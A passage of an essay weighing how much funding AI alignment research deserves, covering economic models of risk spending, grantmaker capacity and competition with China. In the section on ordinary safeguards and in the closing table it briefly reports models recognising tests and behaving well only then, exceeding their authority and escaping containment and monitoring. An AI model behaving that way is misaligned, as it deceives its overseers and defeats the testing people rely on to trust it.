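Even where the cause was misalignment, more funding might not have solved it. thezvi says that researchers know some of the causes but not how to fix the central problem, and Christiano thinks that developers can't yet count on any of the available fixes. The extra money would then have had to fund a search for new ideas, which takes an uncertain amount of time. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development so that alignment research can keep up, which suggests that it sees slow progress on alignment as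 a reason to pause. If so, faster progress would make pauses less necessary, but it might also encourage companies to build more dangerous models sooner.

Suppose a company raises its safety teams' share of research compute from 6% to 8% for a year, taking all of the increase from capability research. Capability research would lose 2% of the year's research compute, whereas a two-week halt to all research would leave 3.8% unused. By this rough calculation, capability research would gain compute on average if the extra safety work had a better than 52% chance of preventing one such halt. If the halt would have affected only half of the research, like the partial pauses of 2026, preventing one would not make up for the lost compute. The extra work would have to prevent at least two or help capability research in some other way.

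## Whether the other priorities are more pressing

If alignment takes chips, people or money from another use, the world loses overall only if those resources would have done more good there. A funder therefore has to compare what the next dollar would achieve in each use. This is a narrower question than whether alignment as a whole matters more than curing disease or staying ahead of China, which is what people often argue about.

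### The next dollar

Economists call this the marginal value of a dollar. It can be low in a very important field, as in this made-up comparison.

| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of solving the problem | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| Current spending per year | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Rise in the chance of success from another $1 million | 0.001 percentage points | 0.05 percentage points |
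| Expected value of that $1 million | $1 million | $5 million |

Even if field A is ten times as important as field B, the next million could do five times as much good if spent on B, if B is small and nobody has funded its easiest projects yet. But a field may also be small because nobody knows what to try, in which case another million may achieve nothing.

An extra dollar also tends to do less good as a cause receives more money. Charities tend to pay for cheap, simple measures first, such as mosquito nets before malaria vaccines. According to *Tehnološka podjetja napovedujejo največji val vlaganj v dobrodelnost* in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, the cost of saving one more child's life could rise from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more as donations from AI wealth grow. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving sees this as good news, presumably because donors would already have paid for the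 cheaper ways to save lives. The higher cost would also weaken the case for giving the next dollar to global health rather than alignment, even if alignment research got no better.

### The call for a third of AI budgets

The best-known target for safety spending comes from Bengio and colleagues, who called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Work on discrimination would therefore count towards it.

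Gan's model gives a rough estimate of the effect of devoting a third of research compute to safety. In its reference case, capability and safety research together use 55% of a laboratory's compute, so a third of that is about 18% of the total, up from 5%. If the increase all came from capability research, the takeoff period would end about 1.8 months later and the laboratory would learn about safety 46% faster. The gains shrink as safety's share grows. The first five extra percentage points of compute add 21% to the original speed of learning, the next five add 16%, and another five would add 13%.

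There is a good economic reason to set some minimum. If an AI system causes a catastrophe, most of the harm falls on people outside the company that built it, so a company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on prevention. But this doesn't show that the minimum should be a third. If research budgets tripled in two years, the required third would triple too, even if the number of good projects didn't.

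For governments, finding good projects would be the harder part. A third of the $5.05 billion in American federal AI grants would be about $1.7 billion a year, or nearly $3 million for each of the roughly 600 technical safety researchers the 2025 tally found worldwide. AI ethics researchers would share that money, though.

### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones works out a spending level from estimates of risk. He starts from the value of about $10 million per life that American agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000.

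In the model, people choose what share of income, s, to spend on reducing a single risk of extinction. They should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption, which happens when

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and is about 180 for an average American. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so people should spend a little under 2% of their income.

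In the full model, effectiveness and the remaining risk can change as spending grows. At Jones's baseline values, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The table shows the results of changing one input at a time.

| Input | Baseline | Alternative | Recommended share of GDP with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
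| Part of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 20% | 5.9% |
| How much of that part a full year's GDP would remove | 50% | 20% | 7.2% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future generations counted | none | one, as large as today's population | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly those where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

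However, the March 2025 draft of the paper seems to contain a mistake that makes these shares too high. Under the baseline assumptions, money can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP removes half of that. This lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 per person at $10 million a life but costs $85,000 per person. Yet the optimal spending in the model is more than one and a half years' GDP over the decade. The equation appears to include the benefit of ten years' spending but the cost of only one.

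With all ten years of cost included, optimal spending in the model is zero at a risk of 1% and stays there until the risk passes about 2.4%. It rises to 8.3% of GDP a year at a risk of 5%, and to the original 15.8% at 10%. In a survey that Jones cites, the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Heavy spending would therefore still make sense to someone who shares that view and expects most of the danger within ten years. In the abstract of the chapter published later, Jones still says that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases considered.

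The value of life makes all the recommendations large, but whether to spend nothing or a large sum depends more on how effective the spending would be, because that is the input people know least about. Jones makes an assumption about what $29 trillion, a year of American GDP, would achieve, while the world probably spends a few billion dollars a year on AI safety. Under that assumption, with a 1% risk, the next $1 billion would save about 41 American lives on average, at roughly $25 million each, which is poor value by the agencies' standard. Nobody knows how effective early spending would be, but if it were ten times as effective as Jones assumes, each life would cost $2.5 million, which is good value even before counting anyone outside the United States.

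Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They find that even at a risk of about 1%, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it, and they call underinvestment in safety and alignment "colossal". But they assume that the payments would remove the risk entirely. The 10% is therefore the value of complete safety, and real research offers much less than that.

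Gilson (2026), in a Stanford article about Jones's work, writes that averting these dangers requires diverting money from the AI race. Jones's model has no AI race, and the money comes out of everyone's consumption instead. Jones does ask at the end whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research, which would make chips more expensive for capability teams. Safety spending in the model also includes anything that lowers the risk, such as better security or defences against engineered viruses, so the model doesn't show that alignment should get the money.

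### Faster progress and competition with China

Jones has also made one of the more careful arguments for accepting some risk from AI. In his 2024 paper *The AI Dilemma*, he asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. He found that quite large risks can be worth taking if AI also helps people live longer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a summary and extension for non-economists, assumes the economy can also grow without advanced AI, which weakens the case for taking high risks.

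The best reply is that alignment spending delays the benefits of AI without cancelling them. Suppose advanced AI would halve the number of deaths in the world from the current 60 million or so a year. In Gan's model, moving five percentage points of compute from capability to safety research delays the end of the takeoff period by 18 days, so about 1.5 million more people would die. In a population of 8 billion, a rise of about 0.02 percentage points in the risk of extinction would cause the same number of expected deaths. The delay is therefore worth accepting if the extra safety research would lower the risk by more than that.

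Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing China in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that superintelligence will determine military power, so the United States must stay ahead. He still considers alignment worthwhile, and wants the United States to have a large enough lead that it can use part of it for safety.

Present alignment spending is too small to affect the race with China much. If all of Anthropic's safety compute had gone to capability research, its capability teams would be about two weeks ahead of where they are now. The argument is stronger against the AI Futures Project's plan to cut capability research to 5% of compute. By Gan's equations, that cut would add 10 to 15 months to the takeoff period, which is close to or beyond the model's 12-month limit. Someone worried about China could consistently oppose that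 plan and still support today's alignment spending, or even spending a third of research budgets on alignment.

### Resilience and ordinary safeguards

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly. They think that trying to build models that can't do harm is a weak defence, because whether an action is harmful often depends on context the model lacks. They would put more effort into resilience, such as securing computer networks and improving defences against disease. These measures would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived.

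*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out a related argument in steps:

1. AI can threaten human existence only with the help of human failings.
2. If so, people can reduce the threat by reducing those failings.
3. There are good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. There is therefore little need to spend much on scenarios such as an AI takeover.

The last step is the weak one, because reducing human failings could remove much of the risk and still leave enough to make alignment the better use of the next dollar. Similarly, a city has good reasons to teach fire safety in schools, but it still needs a fire brigade because some people will be careless anyway.

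Narayanan and Kapoor's case is harder to answer, because it concerns how effective each kind of work is. The break-in at Hugging Face supports them if, as OpenAI's account implies, it was mainly a failure of containment. But ordinary safeguards depend on testing a product before release, and GPT-6 Astra could often tell that it was being tested. A model that can tell may behave well only during tests, so passing them is weak evidence that it will behave well after release. Finding out how such a model would behave when it doesn't think it is being tested is an alignment problem.

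Some people want to fund work on both short-term and long-term risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) questions the need to choose between them and recommends a coordinated approach. This is a fair reply to critics who dismiss long-term risks entirely. Research on present harms has grown alongside safety research, which suggests that both can expand, but a foundation with $10 million left in its budget still has to decide how much to give to each.

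### Whether present methods will work on future systems

Another objection comes from people who worry a great deal about superintelligence. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* argues that ruthless, unaligned superintelligence would almost certainly cause a catastrophe if alignment theory stays anywhere near its current level. It therefore favours ambitious technical work that might apply even to far more capable systems, along with projects that could delay dangerous systems. On this view, much of today's alignment research has low marginal value because it fits models that will soon be obsolete.

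In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) wishes that the typical safety researcher would take on much more ambitious problems, and says that jobs and funding reward less ambitious work. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied that mechanistic interpretability, the detailed study of models' inner workings, was probably bad for AI safety overall because of what its researchers could have done instead. He also thought that its appearance of ambition had made the research worse. One kind of alignment research may therefore have crowded out another, which a figure for total alignment spending would not show.

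The usual reply is that, for now, researchers only need methods that make the next generation of models trustworthy enough to help align the one after, rather than methods that work on superintelligence. The automated studies at Anthropic give this some support, since the agents' methods still helped on somewhat larger models. But all of those models were small, and this approach fails if one generation produces convincing but mistaken research.

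Even if the objection is right, it's a poor reason to move the money to capability research. Faster progress would leave less time to find methods that do work. The objection supports funding different alignment research or slowing down.

### Whether the field can use more money

A field's absorptive capacity is how much more it can spend before extra money achieves little. For AI safety, the main evidence on this comes from grantmakers, whose accounts have changed several times.

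In *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (July 2023), Wentworth reported that the field had just run short of money. For years grantmakers had told him they could fund every promising person and project and still have money left over. Now he was hearing that a Lightspeed Grants round had attracted far more acceptable applications than it could fund, and that the Long-Term Future Fund was also short of money. He said his evidence was mostly word of mouth and the shortage might not last.

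The replies suggest that money wasn't the only limit. A member of FAR.AI agreed that the organisation could use more funding, but another commenter had heard from Open Philanthropy staff that they had too few qualified people to hand out money quickly. Both could be true. In 2022 Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants averaging about $1.3 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund made 135 averaging about $38,000. If a small grant takes nearly as long to assess as a large one, a funder with few staff will favour large ones, and individual researchers will find money scarce even while a big foundation has plenty.

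According to another reply, the funding shortage came partly from the collapse of FTX. Its money had encouraged many people to start projects, and they then had to apply to the remaining funders.

*The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), from the newsletter thezvi, draws on its writer's experience helping the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose its grants. In 2021 he struggled to find worthy applicants. By 2024 there were plenty, and in 2025 many good organisations were growing beyond what the fund could support. This suggests that the amount of funding organisations could use well grew over those four years, although he had too little time to investigate every applicant properly.

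*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that staff at Coefficient Giving expect to direct around $1 billion in AI grants from their main donor in 2026. If they do, outside funding this year will be well above the $100 million to $400 million that older figures suggest, though AI grants also pay for policy and other work. Even the whole $1 billion plus the generous estimate of the companies' safety compute would equal about 0.6% of the four largest technology companies' capital spending.

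The same staff say that critical gaps remain for which they have had no good applications. Filling these gaps means planning a project and finding someone to lead it, which takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications. They closed an open call for proposals to free people for this work. They were also recruiting when they wrote this, so they had a reason to stress the shortage of grantmakers. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* also describes this shortage and estimates that donors had given the field less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026, an amount the field might soon receive every year.

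Wentworth wanted donors to notice that good projects had no money, but by November 2026 Chen's first question was how much safety funding would survive a crash in AI companies' value. One commenter on Chen's questions thought that losing some might be fine, because funding would be worth much less if AI had slowed down. That may be right about the marginal dollar, since there would be more time to solve the problem. But an organisation that had doubled its staff would have to dismiss people it had just trained, so a field that expects unstable funding should build reserves before spending everything it is offered.

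Hiring more grantmakers could increase the amount of funding the field can absorb, as well as help to spend it. In *three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, a grantmaker describes how one new colleague took charge of interpretability and theory and funded dozens of projects, many by capable researchers who would otherwise not have worked on AI safety. A new grantmaker's best grants may be better than the weakest ones that existing staff approved, so the marginal value of funding doesn't have to fall steadily as a funder grows.

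Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* reports that Coefficient now offers founders of new safety organisations up to $20 million, and sometimes more. It also tells small donors that billionaires have funded most of the obvious things. In China, independent safety work has "basically no money", according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*, and talented people who want to do it full-time can't find jobs. Paying a modest salary there might achieve more than another large grant in San Francisco, but Chinese law makes it difficult to fund independent organisations.

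### What wasted money would look like

People who replied to Wentworth disagreed about what would happen if alignment received $100 billion a year. One expected that more than 90% of the field would soon consist of projects that had "alignment" in the title but did nothing to solve the problem. Another argued that cancer research, which is inefficient but well-funded, still discovers more than a perfectly coordinated group of 300 people would.

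If 90% of the $100 billion were wasted, the remaining $10 billion would still be more than the field gets now. The pessimist's argument therefore works only if the bad work damages the good. He thinks it would, because researchers judge one another's papers and grant applications, and once most of them do useless work, they will reward more of it. Cancer research is partly protected from this because clinical trials eventually show whether a treatment helps patients. Alignment has no equally good test, so this danger is more serious than ordinary inefficiency.

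Leicht (2026), in *The Flood*, similarly warns that donating too much money to AI politics through too few organisations could provoke a backlash. Research grants are less visible to voters, but the field also relies on a few funders, whose mistakes would affect much of it.

Several things would suggest that extra money for alignment research was being wasted:

- Pay rises quickly while the number of experienced researchers and the amount of useful work hardly change.
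- Methods that look good in papers fail when other teams try them on newer models.
- AI companies don't use the results, even when they are free and cheap to apply.
- Reviewers who don't know when a grant was made find that recent projects achieved much less per dollar than older ones.

The last of these would be the most informative, and funders could arrange it. They could take the grants that only just met their standard in 2022 and in 2026, and ask outside researchers to compare what each group had achieved after three years. They should compare these marginal grants because the average can stay high while new money achieves almost nothing. Unspent money in a foundation isn't evidence of waste, since the foundation can still use it later.

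### Disagreements of fact and of value

Many of these disputes concern facts, although the facts are hard to get. The table gives findings that should change people's minds.

| Question | Would favour more alignment spending | Would favour another use |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is a catastrophe? | More capable models exceed their authority more often | Several generations of more capable models behave well in tests they can't detect |
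| Does alignment research reduce the risk? | Methods developed on one generation still work on the next | Methods keep failing on newer models |
| Would ordinary safeguards be enough? | Models get past good containment and monitoring | Security teams reliably catch and contain misbehaving models |
| How costly is a short delay? | Chinese companies stay more than a year behind | They are only weeks behind, and being first brings a lasting advantage |

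Some findings are already changing people's estimates of AI risk. After METR reported on how quickly AI research was speeding up, Paul Christiano said there was a "material risk" of an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, according to thezvi's *AI #194*. Thezvi takes the danger seriously but thinks many people have changed their forecasts too much. These are expert judgments rather than measurements. A higher risk would strengthen the case for alignment only if research could still help in the time available. If a takeover were six months away, a new grant for a three-year project would do little, and the money might be better spent on improving security or supporting a pause.

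Other disagreements, such as how much the lives of future people should count, would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. With all ten years of cost included, the recommended spending on a 1% risk in Jones's baseline is zero if only people alive today count, and about 2.7% of GDP a year if one future generation counts too.

How much weight to give future people matters less for policy when the risk is high. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already shows that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters. They add that a democracy can't use an argument based mainly on future generations, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. Even someone who gives future people no weight could support much more alignment research if the risk were 5% and the research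 worked reasonably well, and someone who thought the research achieved nothing could oppose it however much weight they gave future people.

People also disagree about how to weigh a near-certain benefit against a small chance of a much larger one. A donor can buy mosquito nets and be fairly sure that some children will live because of them. The same money spent on alignment will most likely change nothing, but it has a small chance of helping to prevent an enormous loss. A donor who counts only the expected number of lives saved may choose alignment, while one who wants to be confident of having helped somebody will choose the nets. Better evidence about alignment research could narrow their disagreement, but they could agree on every probability and still give to different causes.
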